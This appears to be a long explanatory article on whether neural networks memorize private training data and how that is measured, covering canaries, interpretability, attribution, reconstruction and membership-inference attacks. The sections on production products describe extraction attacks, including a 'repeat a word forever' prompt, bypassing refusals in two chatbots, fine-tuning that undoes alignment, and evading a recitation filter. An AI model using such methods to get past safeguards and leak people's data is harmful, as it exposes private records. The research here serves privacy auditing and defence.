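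Early stopping helped least with the rarest secrets. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 job applications asked for the applicant's favorite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorized these numbers far more strongly when it trained on all 2,000 applications than when it trained on the 20 alone. With only the 20, there was nothing to generalize, so held-out error was lowest after one epoch and training stopped there. With all 2,000, the average held-out error kept improving for several more epochs, and the model saw the 20 secrets again in each one. A company monitoring only that average would have seen no sign of the memorization.

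Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried to reduce memorization by penalizing the model for any token it predicts much better than a second model trained on the other half of the data does. This brought memorization of the 20 numbers close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of accuracy, but the method comes with no guarantee.

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI found that memorization also depends on where a secret appears. They fine-tuned a model with 20 billion weights to classify bank customers' questions, and planted canaries whose answers included a four-digit reference code. When the customer's question also contained the code, the model learned to copy it from there. With the code hidden at test time, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances in training. When the question had "[redacted]" in place of the code, the model could not copy it, and median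 exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances.

This is awkward for companies that strip identifiers before training. If a filter removes Dana's order number from her message but misses it in the reply, the model can predict the number in the reply only by memorizing it. Missing it in both places might be safer with respect to recall, since the model could then copy the number from the message. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested canaries rather than filters, so this is an inference, but it follows quite directly from their result.

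They also found that a canary's measured exposure depends on when it appears in training and which other canaries are present. Canaries had a median exposure of 3.7 when they appeared eight times in the first fifth of training, and the maximum when they appeared eight times in the last fifth. When the learning rate shrank during training, the early canaries had the higher exposure instead. Adding other canaries that appeared more often raised the exposure of canaries seen four times from 3.4 to the maximum. A low exposure is therefore weak evidence about records that appear at other times or alongside different data. This also applies to the Smart Compose test, so Carlini and colleagues overstated what such testing could do when they wrote that it could ensure the model was "never at risk" of exposing anyone's private phrases.

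### A phone number seen once

People who worry about their data usually want to know whether a model has kept a personal detail, such as their phone number, that appeared on one page or in one message.

An example that appears once in the training data may still be seen many times during training. Carlini and colleagues put a nine-digit canary into their financial news once, and the network memorized it completely after many epochs. In another of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, a model that reads screenshots trained for one epoch on 10,000 examples, so a code planted once was seen only once. The code's typical rank among 20,000 candidates was about 1,200, compared with 10,000 for chance. When the data also contained more frequent canaries, its rank improved to about 160. No one would come across a code at that rank by accident, but the single appearance had still affected the model.

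A phone number that appears once among trillions of words probably leaves much less of a trace in the model, and the rarest Smart Compose canaries left no measurable trace. If a company trains for several epochs on a few thousand support chats that include the same number, the model may well be able to repeat it.

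## Why reading the weights does not show whose data they hold

A developer who wanted to settle the matter of the phone number might try looking for it in the weights, since it has white-box access to them. The argument that this won't work, and that assurance must come from somewhere else, has four steps:

1. To assure people that their data are safe, a company has to show which personal data a system holds, who can obtain them, and that it can remove them.
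2. With a database, the company can show this by inspection.
3. It cannot inspect a network's weights in that way.
4. So assurance has to come from testing how the model behaves, or from limits built into its training.

The opening premise is slightly too strict. Differential privacy, one of those limits, caps how much any single record can affect the result of training. It doesn't list what the model holds, but Dana doesn't need a list if the cap is low enough. A company should therefore have to show either what a model holds or that the model can't hold much about anyone.

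The premise about databases is slightly too strong, because a search can miss some of a person's data. A search for "Dana Whitlock" won't find a row in which she misspelled her name or a copy that an analyst saved to a laptop. But a company can fix these problems with a better search and a list of copies, and check that the fix worked.

The conclusion leaves out a third source of assurance, the company's training records. If complete records show that Dana's message was never used in training, nobody has to look for it in the weights. But records don't show what the network retained from its training data, and a company often lacks them for a base model it didn't train.

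Most of the technical disagreement is about the third premise.

### Can anyone read the weights?

Language models can now tell from the weights what some small networks do. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what each network did. The model recognized that one network, given as 17,253 numbers, plays the video game Breakout. It also identified the training language of three small text models, although Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that its stated confidence was only 48 to 62 percent with three languages to choose from.

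Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks, without offering a list of languages. Three of the networks had about 7 million weights each and were trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, or English. In all 15 runs, Claude found the main copying head, a component that detects repeated text and predicts that it will continue as before. It also said every time that the training language was English. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognizes but falls back on prior expectations when asked about training data.

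The test was hard because Kundu had removed the layers that connect the network's internal numbers to characters. Someone with the complete model would probably do better. Still, a dataset's language is one of the broadest facts about it, while Dana's message is a detail only a few dozen tokens long.

Two prominent research teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations of large models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs to investigate unwanted behavior in current models. Smith described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

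In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Even if he is right, an engineer who found a neuron that responds to complaints about missing parcels would not know whose messages produced it, because thousands of customers wrote such complaints and training mixed their effects together.

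Newer tools analyze activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into readable descriptions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A tool like this might reveal that a model connects Dana's name with a refund even if the model's reply doesn't mention one. But a model computes activations only when someone gives it an input, so an examiner must first think to ask about Dana. Using such a tool is closer to running a more sensitive test of behavior than to searching a database.

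### Tracing an output back to the training data

Suppose a model has already produced the sentence "Dana Whitlock's parcel never came". Training-data attribution tries to find the training examples responsible for such an output. The classical method uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on an output *t* would change if a training example *z* had counted slightly more, without retraining the model:

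influence of *z* on *t* = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient for the training example, which determines the direction in which training on it moves the weights. ∇*L*(*t*) measures how such a movement affects the output. *H* contains the second derivatives of the total training loss and corrects for how sharply that loss curves in different directions. If the result for Dana's message is strongly negative, giving the message more weight in training would have made the sentence more likely, so the message is a plausible source.

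The calculation takes a great deal of computing power. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 8 billion of each. The developer also needs a gradient for every candidate example. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) calls influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, and the OLMoTrace tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens for text that matches a model's answer, rather than reading the weights. An index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can find the longest match for a phrase without scanning everything. OLMoTrace keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Matching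 and retrieval take about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same words without it. The tool also misses paraphrases, because it finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in computer code. Renaming the variables broke longer snippets into short matches shared by many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

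Both methods can help a company investigate a leak, but they need an output to start from and the training data to compare it with. They can't list everything else the weights hold. An outsider with only the weights can't use either method, and anyone with the training data can search that data for Dana's name without the model.

### Looking for the place where a text is stored

Some researchers look for "privacy neurons". They take a secret that a model is known to output, work out which neurons contribute most to predicting it, and switch those off. This may stop the model from outputting a card number that the company already knows about, but it doesn't help the company discover other secrets that the model could output.

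*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to edit a model's weights without a list of secrets. The method uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a particular direction. For a single memorized text, some directions are very sharp, because a small change in the weights is enough to disrupt the recitation. These directions differ from text to text, so they look almost flat when averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts depend on remain curved. The researchers averaged the curvature over about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from three layers of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights.

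The edit reduced the share of passages the model recited from 99.9 to 3.4 percent on a set chosen because the model had memorized them. On a separate set of historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. A rival method, which had to be given memorized passages, reduced that rate only to 60 percent.

The edit also damaged other abilities. The model kept nearly all of its skill at logical reasoning, but its math scores fell to between 66 and 74 percent of their original level, and its scores on recalling facts without a source fell to between 74 and 86 percent. In one word problem about sheep, it correctly reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160 but gave the answer as 220. Recall of rare facts declined most. For example, accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent.

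This is the best evidence here against the third premise, because it shows that memorized text leaves a recognizable trace in the weights. But the trace is of memorized text in bulk, and no one can identify a direction that holds Dana's message. Merullo and colleagues think that memorization is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely through the network. The edit also does not show in advance which passages will be among the 3.4 percent that survive.

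A similar limitation seems to apply to image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related measure of curvature could show that a model as a whole had begun to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular image were in its training data.

### Do unreadable weights keep data safe?

A company could turn all this into a defense. If its own engineers can't find Dana in the weights, a thief presumably can't either.

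Weights that are hard to read don't guarantee privacy, because an attacker can extract training data without reading them. Carlini and colleagues planted secret numbers, called canaries, in a model's training data and recovered them by searching through its predictions, without knowing where in the network the numbers were stored. Researchers have also reconstructed training examples from the weights themselves.

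Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this with networks that sort images into two classes. Their attack uses a theoretical result about certain networks that train for long enough. Up to a scaling factor, the weights θ approach a state in which they are as small as possible while still classifying every training example correctly by a fixed margin. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) sets out the conditions for this state, which imply:

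θ = Σ λᵢ *y*ᵢ ∇φ(*x*ᵢ; θ)

In this equation, *x*ᵢ is a training image, *y*ᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), φ is the network's output, ∇φ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and λᵢ is zero or positive. The weights θ are a sum of contributions from individual training images. An attacker who knows θ can start with random images and keep adjusting them, along with the λs, until the right side matches the left. In some cases this recovered a significant fraction of the training images. It can't recover all of them, since λᵢ is zero for any image that the network classifies by more than the minimum margin.

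According to *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023), the attack at first worked only on two-class networks with unusually small starting weights and at most 1,000 training images. The paper extended it to networks with more classes and, for networks trained with a common technique that keeps weights small, to ordinary starting weights. These networks are still very different from commercial language models.

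Text is harder to reconstruct than images because an attacker can't adjust words in small steps, as they can pixels. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore searched existing public text instead of generating new text. They calculated the difference between the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version, then looked for passages whose combined gradients pointed in the direction of that difference. In one experiment, they selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages to stand in for the news articles used in fine-tuning. A model trained on these passages sorted news by topic with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the real data.

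So the difference between two sets of weights reveals a lot about the kind of data a company used. But it wouldn't reveal Dana's message to an attacker who didn't already have it, because the method can select only from texts the attacker supplies.

The difficulty of interpreting a model's weights hinders the company more than a thief. The thief needs only one valid card number and can keep trying new methods on a stolen copy, while the company has to rule out success for every customer and every method. However, the evidence above does not show that a thief could rebuild a chatbot's training data from its weights.

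### Explanations that expose training data

Making a model easier to understand can put people's data at risk. Companies that use neural networks for decisions about people are under pressure to explain those decisions. A common form of explanation scores each input by how much a small change in it would alter the result. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used such scores to judge whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

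A model tends to be confident about its training examples, so small changes to them hardly affect the result and their scores are all close to zero. Scores for other records are often larger and vary more. The attacker submits a record, calculates the variance of its scores and guesses that it was in the training data if the variance is below a threshold.

The attack worked on models trained on shopping histories and on Texas hospital stays. Both models had overfitted; the hospital model scored 98 percent on its training data and 52 percent on new records. The attack did no better than guessing on census records or on a dataset of diabetic patients, where the models performed about equally well on training records and new ones. It also failed on images, because their scores varied too much from one image to the next.

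An attacker who could already calculate the model's loss on a record gained nothing from the explanation. The leak therefore matters most for products that reveal only a decision and the reasons for it. Averaging the scores over many slightly altered copies of the record stopped the attack, but Shokri and colleagues warn that this can make the explanations less faithful to the model.

Explanations that cite training examples are far more dangerous. A system can use influence functions to justify a decision by showing the past records that most affected it. Researchers who repeatedly queried such a system could reconstruct almost the entire training set when the records had many features. Members of minorities were especially at risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

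*Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) analyzes such attacks with game theory, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews research on privacy in explainable AI. The same conflict now affects language models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information in the training data easier to find. OLMo's training data are already public, so the tool mainly saves effort for anyone searching them for such information. If a company offered the same tool for a model trained on private support chats, it would show customers one another's messages. To answer Dana safely, the company would have to run the search itself, verify her identity, and show her only her own record.

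## Recovering training data from products on sale

A stranger who wants Dana's data usually has only an account with a chatbot, without access to its weights or training set. The risk in that case is extraction, which means getting a model to output memorized training data verbatim or nearly so. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes extraction from memorization, which means that the model's weights hold the text in some form. Successful extraction therefore proves that the model memorized the text, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it didn't, because another prompt might have worked.

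A product can hold a great deal of training data that its users almost never see. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes court filings from September 2026 in the New York Times's case against OpenAI. OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million chats that the court had ordered the company to hand over and found 24 verbatim copies, or one in about 830,000 chats. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in the logs. They also sent more than 250 million prompts of their own, partly to models that the public can't use, and recovered pieces of just under 2.6 percent of the articles in dispute. The logs show what ordinary users received, while the results of the prompts are closer to what a determined person could get. Both cover only news text, so they don't show how often personal data come out.

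### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first tried ChatGPT with prompts that had extracted training data from other models. Only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the web, compared with 0.85 percent for a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

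Researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it often switched to unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They labeled 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorized details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in 16.9 percent of those they tested. This rate doesn't apply to everyday answers because the outputs all came from the attack.

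OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the outputs with nine terabytes of web text from public datasets. A long exact match is very unlikely to be chance. In a sample of 494 outputs, however, the comparison found only 70 copies, while a manual Google search found 150.

They also took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced under attack, gave it the beginning of each, and asked for the next 50 tokens. ChatGPT reproduced them exactly in 3.5 percent of cases, and its sibling model did so in 75 percent. Anyone relying on this standard test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorized almost nothing.

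### Whole books from four products

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, from four commercial products between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each product a sentence or two from the start of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to bypass their safeguards.

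The outputs were often slightly wrong, so an exact comparison would have failed. The researchers used a measure called near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words recovered in long matching passages / words in the book

A program finds these passages by lining up the output with the book and marking every run of identical words. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and drops any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins neighboring passages up to ten words apart and drops any result shorter than 100 words. Words in the gaps don't count, and neither do passages that come out in the wrong order, so the score tends to be too low.

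The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Product | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Safeguards bypassed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude also produced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and none of the products got past the first step with the romance novel *The Duchess War*. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues included a novel published in July 2025, after the products' training data ended, and none of the products got past the first step with that one either.

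The table's figures don't show how the companies rank, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each product and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent also reflects its refusals more than how much it memorized, since it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 recovered words. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals.

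The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, when the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, and nobody seems to have publicly repeated the experiment on them. There is some evidence that later models still memorize training data. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word. Those solutions were public, so this is weak evidence of how easily someone could extract personal data from the newer products.

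### How long a match has to be

A short match between a model's output and an existing text is weak evidence that the text was in the training data, because a good language model can often predict the next few words of a text it wasn't trained on. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so an accidental match quickly becomes implausible.

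In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model completes text correctly without having memorized it. They used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated after it. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model completed the next ten correctly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.84 percent of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was prediction rather than memorization. With 50-token completions, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The 0.04 percent came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

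They propose making this comparison a routine part of any claim. A tester calculates the probability that the model generates the suspect text, does the same for *N* similar texts from outside the training data, and computes:

*p* = (1 + number of outside texts that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If the tester calls a text memorized only when *p* is 0.001 or less, they will wrongly call an outside text memorized at most one time in 1,000. This guarantee depends on the outside texts resembling the suspect one, and good matches can be hard to find.

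Without such a check, a method can appear to work when it doesn't. One earlier technique searched for a prompt that would produce a given quotation, and counted the quotation as memorized if the prompt was shorter than the quotation. It succeeded on Llama 2 with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues got the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The technique therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

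The same comparison can detect memorized text that nobody could realistically extract. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the control. They counted a passage as memorized if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the threshold was a probability of about 10⁻²¹. Extracting a passage at that level with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could recover only 12.3 percent of the book word for word.

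### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that some fine-tuned models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book from prompts that contained none of its text. They fine-tuned three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to write a whole passage from a short summary of its plot, then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. The longest single passage was over 460 words.

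Cooper, who co-wrote the study of the four products, accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but rejects the figure of 85 to 90 percent. To get it, Liu and colleagues generated 100 texts for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within any run of five or more words that also appeared in one of the generated texts. Five words is far below the usual minimum, and 100 attempts per excerpt create many chances for an accidental match.

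Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries can reveal the original wording. Suppose the prompt for Dana's message is "A customer whose parcel never came asks for a refund to her card," and the model writes, "My parcel never came, please refund the card." That matches eight consecutive words of the original, but any competent writer could have produced them from the summary. Liu and colleagues removed runs of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but the longest shared run here is three words, so all eight would still count. Only the digits 4417, which the summary omits, would be real evidence that the model had memorized the message.

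Cooper also complained that the paper didn't report how long the matches were and hadn't run the procedure on books published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues wrote in a conference abstract that fine-tuning on synthetic stories gave "near-zero extraction", but Cooper pointed out that GPT-4o had scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale* after that kind of fine-tuning.

A revised version of the paper doesn't mention Cooper's note, but it drops the "near-zero" wording and supplies some of the missing data. Runs of only five to nine words make up 76.6 percent of the covered text when the fine-tuning and test books are by different authors, and 89.8 percent when they are by the same author. The revision also compares books with text generated for unrelated books. The average score for these mismatched pairs is 11.1 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the different-author experiments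 and 35.2 percent in the same-author ones.

That comparison answers the objection about common phrases fairly well. It doesn't address leaking prompts, because a summary of one book reveals nothing about another. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its excerpt and the longest match the model produced, but the doubt is about the short matches. A test on new books, with summaries of those books, would settle the question.

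The headline percentage is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much the models memorized. The long matches still matter, because matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9 percent of the children's novel *Coraline*. The distinction has practical consequences, since people preparing copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper about the paper, and courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain copies.

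### Refusals and output filters

Companies can train a model to refuse requests for protected text, or add an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. Both make accidental leaks less likely without requiring the company to remove the text from the model's weights. The ChatGPT experiment shows that chat training can leave the text there.

Customers can sometimes undo a model's alignment training by fine-tuning it, which several companies allow. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of news articles from its earlier training, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens.

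Gemini 2.5 Pro has a filter that returns an empty answer labeled "recitation" and sometimes names the book. Ahmed and colleagues triggered it but still recovered three quarters of a novel. A filter that looks for exact copies misses slightly altered ones. In the *Da Vinci Code* test, the share of the book that could be recovered within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3 to 18.7 percent when Cooper and colleagues included passages that differed by up to five tokens.

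Private data are harder to filter than published text. A company can block a passage from a novel by comparing answers with a stored copy of the book. To block Dana's message in the same way, it would have to keep the message, or some fingerprint of it, possibly after promising to delete it. A filter for card numbers needs no stored copy, but it wouldn't recognize her complaint as private. Anyone who steals the weights can also run the model without the filter.

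The post *Extracting training data from ChatGPT* borrows computer security's distinction between an exploit, which is a particular attack, and a vulnerability, which is the flaw that makes the attack possible. The exploit was a request to repeat a word forever, which OpenAI could easily block. The vulnerability is that the model has memorized training data and can stop behaving like a chatbot, so a quite different prompt might work next time.

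### From best sellers to a single message

*Harry Potter* is close to the worst case for memorization because so many copies and quotations of it are online. Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.70. By contrast, Cooper and colleagues tested *Killer Instinct*, a book in Llama 3.1's training data, and found only one passage that the model had detectably memorized. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences, but an average like that is a poor guide to how much a model memorizes of a text that appears once.

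A customer support message that appeared once in web-scale training data is probably far harder to extract than the text of a best-selling book, unless a company has also fine-tuned a model on that message repeatedly.

An attacker may also need to know how a text begins in order to extract it. Anyone can look up the first line of a novel, but few people know how Dana's message begins. The attack on ChatGPT needed no such knowledge and exposed people's contact details, but the attackers couldn't choose whose. Nasr and colleagues warn that someone may find prompts that target particular data.

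Published extraction rates also leave out almost all private records, because researchers count only what they can match to a reference copy, usually from the public web. If ChatGPT had produced somebody's private message, researchers comparing it with the web would have counted it as invented. Dana's message, at 14 words, is also too short for such tests. A random number can be convincing evidence of extraction at a shorter length than prose, but four digits are too few if the attacker makes thousands of attempts, because some guesses will be right by luck.

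The company that trained on the message can run a much better test because it has the original records to compare with. If it also has the model from before chat training, it can test that version too, as the researchers recommend in their post.

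## Membership inference and privacy audits

A company that has the original records can also look for subtler evidence than a reproduced passage. Training on Dana's message may have made the model slightly better at predicting it, even if no prompt would ever produce it. Membership inference uses this kind of evidence to judge whether a given record was in a model's training data. Whoever does this must already have the record, so they learn only whether it was used in training.

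Revealing that a person's record was in a model's training data can be enough to harm them. Suppose a clinic that treats only HIV patients trains a model on their routine blood tests, and an insurer already has Dana's results from another doctor. If the insurer can tell that her results were in the training data, it learns that she has HIV, which the results did not show. It would learn much less if the clinic had also trained on healthy volunteers, and almost nothing from discovering that a web crawl included a public page about her. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) count an attack as a privacy violation if it reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset, however many others it misses.

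### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. But some records are easy to predict. A model does well on "Where is my parcel?" whether or not it has seen that message, and it may still do badly on an odd message after training on it. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues developed for models that classify things, therefore works out what to expect for each record separately:

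1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's and trains many reference models, half of them with Dana's record and half without it.
2. Each reference model gives the correct answer for her record some probability *p*. The attacker converts this to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because on that scale the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it.
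4. The attacker queries the target model and calculates the same number for it.
5. The attacker compares the heights of the two curves at that number:

Λ = (height of the "with" curve) / (height of the "without" curve)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Suppose the models trained without Dana's record average 2 on this scale (a probability of 88 percent), the models trained with it average 4 (98 percent), and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 4, Λ is *e*², or about 7.4, so that score is about 7.4 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.

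For small image datasets, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models, which took about six minutes each. A version that needs less compute trains only models without the record and checks how unusual the target model's confidence on that record is compared with theirs.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that an attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the simple loss attack was correct 59.4 percent of the time and LiRA 63.8 percent, when half the photographs were from the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the loss attack found 0.0 percent of the training photographs and LiRA found 8.4 percent. A low loss is poor evidence that a model saw a record, although a high loss is good evidence that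 it did not.

False positives matter so much because most people are not in any given dataset. Imagine that the HIV clinic trained on 200 patients from a city of 100,000, that the insurer tests everyone, and that LiRA works as well on blood tests as it did on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Patients flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 60% of the time for both groups | 120 | 39,920 | 0.3% |
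| LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 17 | 100 | 14% |
| LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.001% | 4 | 1 | About 80% |

The 60 percent attack identifies the most patients, but the insurer learns almost nothing about any of them from its results. The strictest attack misses 98 percent of the patients, but the few it identifies face a serious privacy risk.

### Language models are harder to attack

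Developers of large language models often train on each text only once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Most attackers also can't train even one reference model of that size. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), an auditor usually has one deployed model and can't train others, so they can't use the strongest attacks.

Researchers have proposed many attacks that need less computation. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Several early papers reported about 0.8, but their training texts came from before the model's cutoff date and their outside texts from after it, so an attack could succeed just by distinguishing older texts from newer ones.

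In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by matching the two groups on quality, date and vocabulary as far as the data allowed. They tried 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best average AUC was 0.68. One of the simplest attacks reached this score by comparing the model's loss on a text with how far a file-compression program can shrink that text. When they mismatched the groups again, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42.

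These attacks might be weak because they use little compute, or because language models reveal little about single texts. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) ran LiRA on models with up to a billion weights, training more than 4,000 reference models in all. When they trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. More passes made the attack stronger, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs. A company that fine-tunes a model with repeated passes over a small set of support chats is closer to the ten-epoch case.

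Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most confidently for one model, 713 really were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of these with a 90 percent chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. So an attacker can detect that a model trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to repeat it.

### One message or a whole archive

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the attacker an almost perfect reference model. They repeated a late stage of training for the one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, after adding one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The original model had trained on the same data in the same order, but without the added documents, so it served as the reference.

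For documents inserted once, training raised the model's probability for each token by about 2 percent on average. The effect was clear, since the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, but documents varied too much for it to show whether a particular document had been inserted. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the basic attack caught 3.8 percent of the inserted documents and a refined version caught 8.8 percent. If only 0.2 percent of the documents tested had been in the training data, as with the clinic's patients, more than 99 percent of the documents flagged by the basic attack would be false positives.

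Short posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were an exception. The attack caught 52 percent of them with a threshold set just for them. That should worry Dana a little, since her message is also short and formulaic. But an attacker would need other support messages that the company hadn't used, and a very good reference model. The average catch rate across all kinds of document fell from 16.5 to 8.2 percent when the attack used a reference model retrained on the same data in a different order.

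A collection of documents is far easier to detect than a single one. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to give an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A newspaper with a large archive can therefore detect training on its data much more easily than a customer with one message, provided it has comparable articles that the company could not have used. Repetition also makes detection easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers eight times each, the attack identified 79 percent of them at a false-positive rate of about 1 percent.

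A document's effect fades as training continues. Documents from early in the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. But turning the model into a chatbot removed only about a tenth of the average remaining effect.

### Can an attack prove that a company used a text?

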